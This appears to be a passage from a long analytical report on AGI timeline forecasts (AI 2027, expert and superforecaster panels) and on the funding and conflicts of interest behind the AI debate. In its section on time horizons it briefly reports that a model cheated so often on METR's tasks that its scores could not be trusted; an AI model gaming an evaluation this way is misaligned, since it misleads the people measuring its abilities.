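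Meanwhile, critics had found faults in the modelling. Part of it extrapolated the length of software tasks that AI can finish, and assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into five years. Peter Johnson, a commenter on Reddit and LessWrong, objected that the starting point then hardly matters, and that even "a sloth with an abacus" would arrive at AGI within a few years. The authors admitted that they had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty" way, but said they had relied more on a second method, which estimated the gaps between benchmark scores and real work.

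Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, challenged the later part of the story. The authors thought that people alone would need about a century to reach full superintelligence, but that AI's help would cut this to about a year, with research running some 250 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, an engineering rule, the total speed-up cannot exceed one divided by the share of the work that stays slow. A 250-fold speed-up therefore requires less than 0.4% of the work to stay slow.

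The authors endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that AI better than the best researchers at everything would leave no step that only people could do. He accepted that limited computing power for experiments might still hold it back. Newman's objection has held up fairly well, because the authors have since found that they left out the time it takes to retrain a model whenever someone invents a better algorithm.

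Lifland and Kokotajlo both pushed their forecasts later over the rest of 2025. In July, Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033, after corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In November, Kokotajlo wrote that events were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario and that his own estimate was now around 2030.

Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, treated Kokotajlo's revision as a retraction. He had earlier called the scenario a work of fiction and "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having been misled. Marcus concluded that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term and never had been. The revision does not support that much confidence, because a median of 2030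 leaves a substantial chance of AGI before the term ends in January 2029.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responded to the press coverage. It objected that The Guardian and other newspapers had implied that the forecasters were once confident of 2027, and had compared their old mode with new figures that were closer to medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. These delays are much smaller than the earlier changes in their forecasts. Kokotajlo's 2018 forecasts had implied a median of about 2070, and Lifland's median was still 2060 in 2021.

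The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

A few months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) introduced a new method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In its simplest version, the excess speed-up (the speed-up minus one) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log<sub>2</sub> 19). At five months each, these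 would take about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the first half of 2028.

The result depends heavily on the starting speed-up. A study by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low. Anthropic's survey of its own staff gave 4 times. If the forecast starts from 1.04 and nothing else changes, the wait is about 44 months and ends around 2030. The forecast comes from an independent nonprofit, but it rests partly on what a company's employees think of their own product. The forecasters expect those employees to exaggerate, but point out that a constant bias would not explain why the reported speed-up keeps growing.

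The same update made the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Anyone who expects governments to intervene should therefore expect later dates.

### What experts and companies expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Assuming that science continued without serious disruption, the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060. But when the 2023 respondents were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, their 50% date was 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two answers should be close, and the 69-year gap shows how much a survey's wording can affect its result.

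The answers on catastrophe also varied with the question's wording. Depending on the version, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing among the weaknesses of such surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring on the first number people see. According to the review, asking one panel the same questions repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

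The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has run a panel of this kind, known as LEAP, since June 2025, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of frontier companies. LEAP also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

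The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the AGI forecasts LEAP collected in spring 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed experts on the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert estimate was 10% if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030 and 2% if it progressed slowly. Neither estimate is a forecast of extinction, and because each assumes a particular pace of progress, neither is an overall probability.

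Company leaders expect much faster progress, predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Murphy and colleagues. They see unreleased models, so they may know something the panel does not, but they also raise money from investors who hope to profit from such AI. LEAP's industry experts made much the same forecasts as its academics and policy researchers, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. This is limited evidence that working in the industry is not enough to make people predict such early dates, but we can infer little from it about chief executives, whose stakes are far larger.

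Sceptics of rapid change are often forecasting AI's adoption and economic effects rather than its capabilities. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, because it would profitably take over only a small share of tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect slow adoption. Narayanan is also a co-author of the LEAP paper, in which the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, compared with about 4% in late 2024. That would be rapid growth, but most work hours would still not involve AI.

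### Why the dates differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the questions stand next to the answers.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
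| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work | 50% by December 2030 |
| Lifland, January 2026 | The same | 50% by January 2035 |
| Heads of frontier companies | "Human-level" or "superhuman" AI, by their own definitions | 2026–2029 |

LEAP's definition includes a cost limit and requires agreement among experts, while Kokotajlo's has neither condition but requires greater ability. A footnote to the institute's post describes AGI differently again, as AI that outperforms the best human on the vast majority of desk tasks.

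The panel's median date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the panel gives an 80% chance. Its overall chance of AGI by 2050 is thus only about 40%, and rough interpolation puts the date for an overall 50% chance in the late 2050s. Definitions therefore cannot account for the whole gap of more than two decades between the panel and Kokotajlo, who also disagree about the pace of progress.

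However, forecasts of capability and forecasts of adoption can both be right. Murphy and colleagues told panellists to ignore adoption when judging AI progress, since regulation or habit might keep people from using abilities that already exist. For AI's effect on society by 2040, experts on the panel gave the highest probability, 35%, to an impact comparable with electricity, the same comparison Narayanan and Kapoor make.

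### A forecast that events checked in weeks

One LEAP question from spring 2026 used a measure called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has an AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 80% horizon is the human time at which that chance is 80%. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and that the tasks are tidier than most real jobs.

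When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Panellists forecast the longest one that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about double the longest horizon in April. With more than seven months of the year left, this result had passed the public's median forecast and was within 24 minutes of the other two.

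The measurement was imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours. It also reports METR's judgement that companies' internal models were probably already at three to four hours between mid-February and mid-March. If so, the panel's forecast for December was a level that internal models had reached before the survey began.

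The experts' median may still turn out to be close, but a final score of just over three hours would reflect the benchmark's limits more than AI's abilities. Metavert found that the highest 80% horizon in METR's file on 6 October was still 3.1 hours, because METR had not added any newer frontier models. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

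### How other forecasts have done

Experts have also underestimated AI in mathematics. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million award. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). Some doubters argued that AI could not supply the new concepts such problems require. Others pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

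A year later OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They solved it within 88 hours, as Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported. The Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped to prove in November, is another Millennium Prize Problem. Two organisations that work on proof-checking software endorsed that proof the day after it was announced, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

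A standard way to score forecasts is to square the error, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The median expert's forecast of 20% by 2030 scores 0.64, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One such miss proves little, since events with a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time. But it is consistent with what the Forecasting Research Institute found when it scored 38 short-term questions from its 2022 forecasting tournament. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both had underestimated progress in AI.

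*AI 2027* has mostly erred in the opposite direction. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum post, noted that the scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. The post also said that the steepest of the scenario authors' curves put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of that year. METR's figure for GPT-5.2, released in December, was 66 minutes. In mid-2026 the scenario's authors estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. They also counted some predictions as outright misses: China had not merged its AI projects, and a poll measure of public concern about AI had not risen as they expected.

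The authors assigned these grades themselves, and the result depends on which measures they include. Even so, a forecast that somewhat overestimates the pace of progress can be more useful than one that greatly underestimates it. In mathematics and software, events in 2026 have matched Kokotajlo's forecasts better than the median expert's.

LEAP's broadest question about progress is harder to score. It offered three descriptions of AI in 2030, and Murphy and colleagues reported a 23% chance of the "rapid" one and a 28% chance of the "slow" one. But the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description in 2030, so an answer of 25% for "rapid" could come from someone certain that a quarter of the panel would choose it, whatever chance they gave rapid progress itself. After critics objected, the Forecasting Research Institute revised how it reported the result, according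 to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The "slow" description is already wrong on one point, its prediction that AI will rarely find new solutions to difficult problems.

The panel also gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models.

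Neither the companies' predictions nor the slow-diffusion view has been settled yet. The dates the company leaders predict run as late as 2029, and their definitions are loose enough to argue over. The slow-diffusion view concerns changes that would take decades.

### From forecasts to officials

Company leaders have taken their forecasts to government. Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting comments for a national AI plan, Anthropic told it that AI with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive in late 2026 or 2027. The company asked for stricter controls on chip exports, more government testing of models, and 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. The near date made all these requests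 more urgent. Anthropic itself would have benefited from the new electricity, which is a conflict of interest, though it may well have believed its forecast.

Vance's interview is good evidence that *AI 2027* got attention at the top of government, but not that it changed anything, since his public position had not visibly moved. In February 2025, two months before its publication, he told an international summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. After reading a story in which a race with China ends in catastrophe, he still gave competition with China as the reason a pause might not work.

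Marcus goes much further, claiming that the United States built its "entire national policy" around the idea that AGI was imminent. He cites the similarity between the scenario's talking points and Washington's, and the podcasts that he thinks the White House listens to. But officials could have picked up the same ideas from company leaders, who were giving similar dates, or from an existing concern about China. Krishnan's anger, which Marcus describes second-hand, suggests that he took the forecast seriously, but it doesn't show that he made any decision because of it. Evidence of influence on policy would be an order or bill that relied on the scenario, or an official who dropped an earlier plan after reading it.

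LEAP is also meant for policymakers, and its organisers chose experts officials would be likely to consult. A government that planned around the panel's median forecast would not have expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem until well after 2030.

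## Who pays for each side of the debate?

AI companies and their investors have far more money than anyone else in the debate, but they spend nearly all of it on building and selling AI. Much smaller sums go to outside researchers, campaigners, journalists and political committees. For some of these purposes, safety philanthropists appear to spend more than the companies. Some donors also have ties to both sides. Two of the biggest funders of work on extinction risk were among Anthropic's first investors, and Anthropic pays for campaigns to regulate its own industry.

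### Companies, their staff and their investors

Anthropic's stock market listing put a public price on holdings that outsiders previously had to estimate. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) found that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards. Together, these were worth roughly $235 billion at the offer price, after subtracting the cost of exercising the options. By one estimate, up to 2,800 of about 5,300 employees held more than $10 million each. Most Anthropic researchers who comment on AI policy therefore have a large personal stake in the company's share price.

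Other technology companies own much of Anthropic too. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Google held roughly 14%, under a contractual cap of 15%, and that outside estimates put Amazon's share in the mid-to-high teens. Google would therefore profit if Anthropic, a direct competitor, succeeded.

a16z is the most prominent venture capital firm in the debate. It announced more than $15 billion in new funds in January 2026 and has invested in OpenAI, Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral, and Safe Superintelligence. According to Gage, its founders, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants one federal law to pre-empt state AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Theirs was a personal gift, so it is better evidence of Brockman's views than of company policy, though Gage describes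 it as OpenAI money.

Anthropic has funded advocates of the opposite policy. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Its employees had also given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four candidates by March, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Industry money therefore supports both sides of the argument over regulation.

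Some company giving looks more like ordinary philanthropy but also serves the business. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, and $150 million to Claude Corps, a fellowship that places coaches in nonprofits to help them use AI. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) quotes the objection that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". A nonprofit that learns to use Claude may benefit and may also become a customer.

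### Safety philanthropy

The largest funder of AI safety work outside the companies is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The organization grew out of effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where the evidence suggests a donation will do the most good. Since 2014 it has directed more than $8 billion to causes that include global health and animal welfare, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Its spending on AI is therefore much smaller than that total.

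According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August of that year alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of these commitments run for several years, so recipients will spend the money more slowly than the totals suggest.

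Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even if it is working against its developers, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient also approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after first speaking to him, to start an institute that would draw top mathematicians into safety research. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. That helps researchers who are in a hurry, but it also gives a few grantmakers great power over which safety research happens. In October 2025, Coefficient acknowledged that it held a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

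Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He says his donations paid for about $51 million of grants in 2024. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a holding of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu, which the institute valued at about $665 million in its tax filing. That value is uncertain because selling so much of a thinly traded cryptocurrency lowers its price. The institute later organised the pause letter and the call to prohibit superintelligence.

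Moskovitz and Tallinn also helped pay for the technology they worry about. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists the two men among the safety movement's most influential donors and among Anthropic's early investors. Dario Amodei approached Tallinn for money in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), and Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, worth $124 million, that May. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried also financed safety grants, invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. After FTX collapsed in fraud, its bankruptcy administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion.

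Anthropic's success has not turned the donors Tallinn and Moskovitz into advocates of faster development. Tallinn's stake made him a billionaire, but *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said of AI training in December 2026 that "that process needs to stop". A halt would probably reduce the value of his shares. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article in which Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". In early 2025 the couple moved their stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. They may still have a conflict of interest, because a higher Anthropic share price would give the nonprofit more to spend on causes they may care about.

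### What Anthropic's listing means for donors

The listing could multiply the money available to charity, although no one knows how much will go to AI safety. TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's charitable commitments were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. Canelakes breaks the commitments into the company's Public Benefit Fund, shares pledged by employees, and the shares Anthropic will add to match those pledges.

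The fund holds 846.8 million shares, or about $80 billion at that price. Employees had pledged an estimated $23 billion, and matching would add about $53 billion. Anthropic matches pledges from longer-serving staff three to one and those from newer staff one to one. Weinberg notes in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the new shares dilute other investors' holdings.

All three parts rise and fall with the share price. The same calculation gives about $136 billion at the offer price. Fortune reported in December that the shares were about 45% above that price on the 4th, which would raise the total to nearly $200 billion.

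Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their own shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found that each held about 240 million shares. At $83 a share, the pledge is worth about $112 billion (7 × 240 million × $83 × 0.8). A month earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, based the estimate on the last private share price. Transformer estimated $37.8 billion in March, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders may still change their minds.

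Charities will have to wait for most of this money. Many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait up to a year after the listing. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let donors take the tax deduction now and choose the recipients later. The law does not require these accounts to pay out a minimum amount each year.

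Anthropic's fund is a wholly owned company rather than an independent charity, and it has no published timetable for giving. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic promises that none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political giving. That promise doesn't cover Anthropic's other money or its employees' donations, so the company could keep supporting Public First Action.

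Much of the staff money may go to malaria nets or animal welfare. But if even 1% of the $156 billion went to AI safety, the field would get about $1.6 billion, more than Coefficient committed to it in 2024 and 2025 combined. Coefficient is already helping the groups it funds grow, partly so they can use new donations well.

Some safety campaigners expect to get none of this money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group for that reason. A refusal alone can't establish that, as a funder might think her approach won't work. Her suspicion will be easier to test once Anthropic's employees have made enough grants for outsiders to see whether groups that want to halt AI receive any.

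### Foundations, unions and governments

Traditional foundations pay for much of the work on present harms. Timnit Gebru started the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from donors that included the Ford and MacArthur foundations and George Soros's Open Society Foundations. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a larger coalition led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years. Present-harms work therefore has substantial backing too, although the coalition also pays for education and the arts. Gage found no political spending by this camp in the 2026 elections.

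The populist groups rely on a different mix of donors. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that attacks the AI industry's favoured candidates, has received money from AI-industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. In July 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the teachers' federation $23 million for its new academy, which trains teachers to use AI. The union can consistently want its members to understand AI and oppose the industry's politics, but a classification based on funding would have to put it on both sides.

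Governments fund AI safety research and also buy from AI companies. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, with Anthropic and Amazon among the partners. The same year, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A ministry that buys AI has a direct interest in its development, but a contract for a service is weak evidence of the government's view of extinction risk.

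### Think tanks, fellowships and the press

In Washington, both safety donors and technology companies have paid for expertise that officials use. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND, a large policy research organisation, more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. Politico reported that year that Open Philanthropy also financed the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. A few weeks later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported another programme, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, that placed AI fellows in Congress. Critics could reasonably ask who chose the fellows in both programmes and whether the fellows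 worked on bills that affected their sponsors.

Safety donors also support specialist reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters, places them in newsrooms and publishes Transformer, a news site about AI policy whose primary funder is Coefficient. The center does not accept contributions from frontier AI developers or personal donations from their employees. That rule prevents the most obvious conflict of interest with the companies, but not one with safety donors. Transformer discloses these links in its articles, including its report on Anthropic's donors. It also runs the campaign finance tracker that supplies many of Gage's spending figures, but those figures come from federal filings that anyone can check.

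AI companies pay news publishers mostly for the right to use their articles. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the Journal's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, agreed in 2025 to license its work to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. OpenAI also funded new local newsrooms for Axios in four American cities. Unlike Tarbell's money, licensing fees don't support reporting on AI in particular, but they are large enough to create a conflict of interest for publishers, even if reporters have no part in the deals.

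### Forecasters and evaluators

Funding matters especially for groups that measure AI's abilities, because all sides cite their results. METR, whose time horizons appear in many forecasts, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It has accepted free model access and computing credits from companies, which it needs for its tests. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large AI companies. It also has a new three-year, $68 million grant from Coefficient, more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years. If Epoch reported that progress was speeding up, a sceptic could therefore suspect the influence of either the companies or Coefficient.

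Epoch's best-known funding dispute concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved fewer than 2%. Epoch did not acknowledge OpenAI's support in its paper until around that date. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was paying, or that it could see most of the problems and solutions.

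Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. OpenAI had promised orally not to train its models on the problems. In January 2025, Epoch said it would withhold the solutions to 50 of the problems as a safeguard.

Epoch tested the released version of o3 that April and found that it solved about 10% of the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because its earlier result came from a different version of o3 with more computing power, and Epoch used a different selection of problems. But people who saw the first score without knowing about the funding lacked a reason to check it that they should have had.

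Donations from Anthropic's employees may create a less visible version of the same problem. In February 2026 the company recommended that outside bodies review its safety claims, and required that these reviewers have no financial interest in it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on this policy, co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He has written that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for potential reviewers. This is a gap in such rules, since a group might hesitate to criticise a company whose staff it hopes will donate. Several possible recipients, including the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy on donations from frontier companies' employees.

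### What the billion-dollar tally counts

The best-known total for funding of work on AI existential risk comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies the technology press and criticises what she calls AI panic. In her Techdirt article *2023*, she counted half a billion dollars given by effective altruist organisations since 2014, or about $50 million a year. Most came from Open Philanthropy. Other money came from Tallinn's fund, FTX's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants. Weiss-Blatt used the funders' websites and public donation databases. She did not count funding for work on present harms such as discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs.

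*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that her total had passed $1 billion by November 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research as evidence that donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. The increase is plausible, since Coefficient's figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, which would roughly double the earlier total even if nobody else had given anything. Her total is now out of date, because Coefficient expected to commit as much in 2026 alone.

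The precise total is less certain. Weiss-Blatt's later list of donors includes Buterin, whose gift to the Future of Life Institute was worth more on paper than everything she had counted by 2023. Including it at full value would push the total well above $1.5 billion. Adding up every announced grant could also overstate the total, because FTX's bankruptcy administrators recovered some of the Future Fund's grants, and money that one fund gives to another could be counted twice.

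Treating the whole sum as spending on persuasion is a more serious problem. The sum includes laboratory research, data collection and training for scientists, much of which AI companies can use themselves. Open Philanthropy also funded alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the hundreds of organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map are more fragmented than her account suggests. Shared donors do not prove that these organisations coordinate, but they make the field more dependent on a few people's judgement than the number of organisations suggests.

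A fair comparison has to match the purpose of the spending as well as its size.

| Purpose | Safety philanthropists | Companies, their leaders and investors |
|---|---|---|
| Outside safety research | Coefficient committed $351 million in 2025 | A joint industry fund started in 2023 with just over $10 million, partly from Tallinn and other philanthropists |
| Safety research inside companies | Some grants to OpenAI and Anthropic | Total unknown |
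| Political groups | Amount unclear, because some donors are hidden | $75 million from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, and $40 million from Anthropic for the other side |
| News organisations | Grants to Tarbell and Transformer | Licensing deals, one reportedly worth over $250 million |
| Building AI | Early stakes in Anthropic | $81.3 billion from Anthropic's share sale alone |

Safety philanthropists have the larger published budget for outside research. OpenAI may change this. In October 2025 it said its foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, but it did not specify how much each would get. Known political donations from three sources at a16z and OpenAI exceed Anthropic's, but both totals are small compared with what the companies spend on their products.

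The largest missing figure is what companies spend on their own safety research. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the research team never received it. Without audited budgets, outsiders cannot tell whether companies spend more on safety than philanthropists do.

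### Money that outsiders cannot trace

Weiss-Blatt could compile her tally because many safety funders publish their grants. No similar database covers companies' payments to think tanks, consultants and trade groups, so searching public records will tend to find more philanthropic than corporate money. Coefficient's public list also omits some of its grants.

American charities must report their large donors to the tax authorities, but most don't have to name them publicly. Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action, but the group is a social-welfare nonprofit and doesn't have to identify its other donors. Moskovitz's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit that now holds his Anthropic shares. Donor-advised funds may make more donations hard to trace in future, because they report their grants without saying which donor recommended them. If Anthropic's employees use these funds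 to support groups that evaluate the company, the public may never learn which groups they funded.

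## How can funding shape opinion, and how much should a listener discount for it?

Funders can affect what the public hears about AI in at least six ways. They can give people a reason to adopt a view, back people who already hold it, choose which questions researchers study, control data and computing power, publicise the findings they like, and keep quiet about the rest. Only the first has to change anyone's mind. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues describe most of these routes in social media research and expect the same for AI. They argue from cases, many of them involving Meta. They also have a stake, as academics who want more public money and data for academics, so their individual cases deserve more weight than their overall verdict.

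### Incentives

Someone who takes a sponsor's money can stay honest and still drift towards the sponsor's view. Almost every study involves choices about what to measure, for how long and by what standard of proof, and a researcher who hopes for a particular answer may find the choices that favour it more sensible.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta. In 2010 its researchers accepted a result as evidence that Facebook improved well-being if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. In 2024 a team of Meta staff and academics found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform before the 2020 US election. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only 1.5% of the time, but the team had tested many outcomes. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 7.6%, so they called the effect not significant, although it would have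 met the 2010 standard. The contrast shows how much discretion researchers have, but it doesn't show that anyone used it to please Meta, because the adjustment is normal practice and the studies are fourteen years apart.

Medicine has better evidence on how much room for judgement matters. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combined reviews published between 1998 and 2023 and found that industry-sponsored studies were on average 1.4 times more likely to report significant results in the sponsor's favour. Among observational studies, where researchers choose whom to compare and how, the odds were 22.4 times higher. The gap was much smaller in randomised trials. Claims about AI risk often depend on forecasts and personal judgement, which leave even more freedom than an observational study. That makes a large bias possible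 in either direction, but we cannot estimate its size from drug research. We also cannot tell how much of the gap in medicine comes from incentives, because companies may have chosen researchers whose methods suited them.

A financial stake doesn't always produce bias. In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, DellaVigna and Hermle (2014) examined film reviews in outlets whose owners also owned film studios. News Corp, for example, then owned both The Wall Street Journal and 20th Century Fox. Because a newspaper and a studio might also share their owner's tastes, they used a matching procedure to separate taste from bias. They found no evidence that the outlets favoured their owners' films. One possible reason is that readers can check a review by watching the film, whereas they have no such way to check a forecast for 2035.

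### Selection

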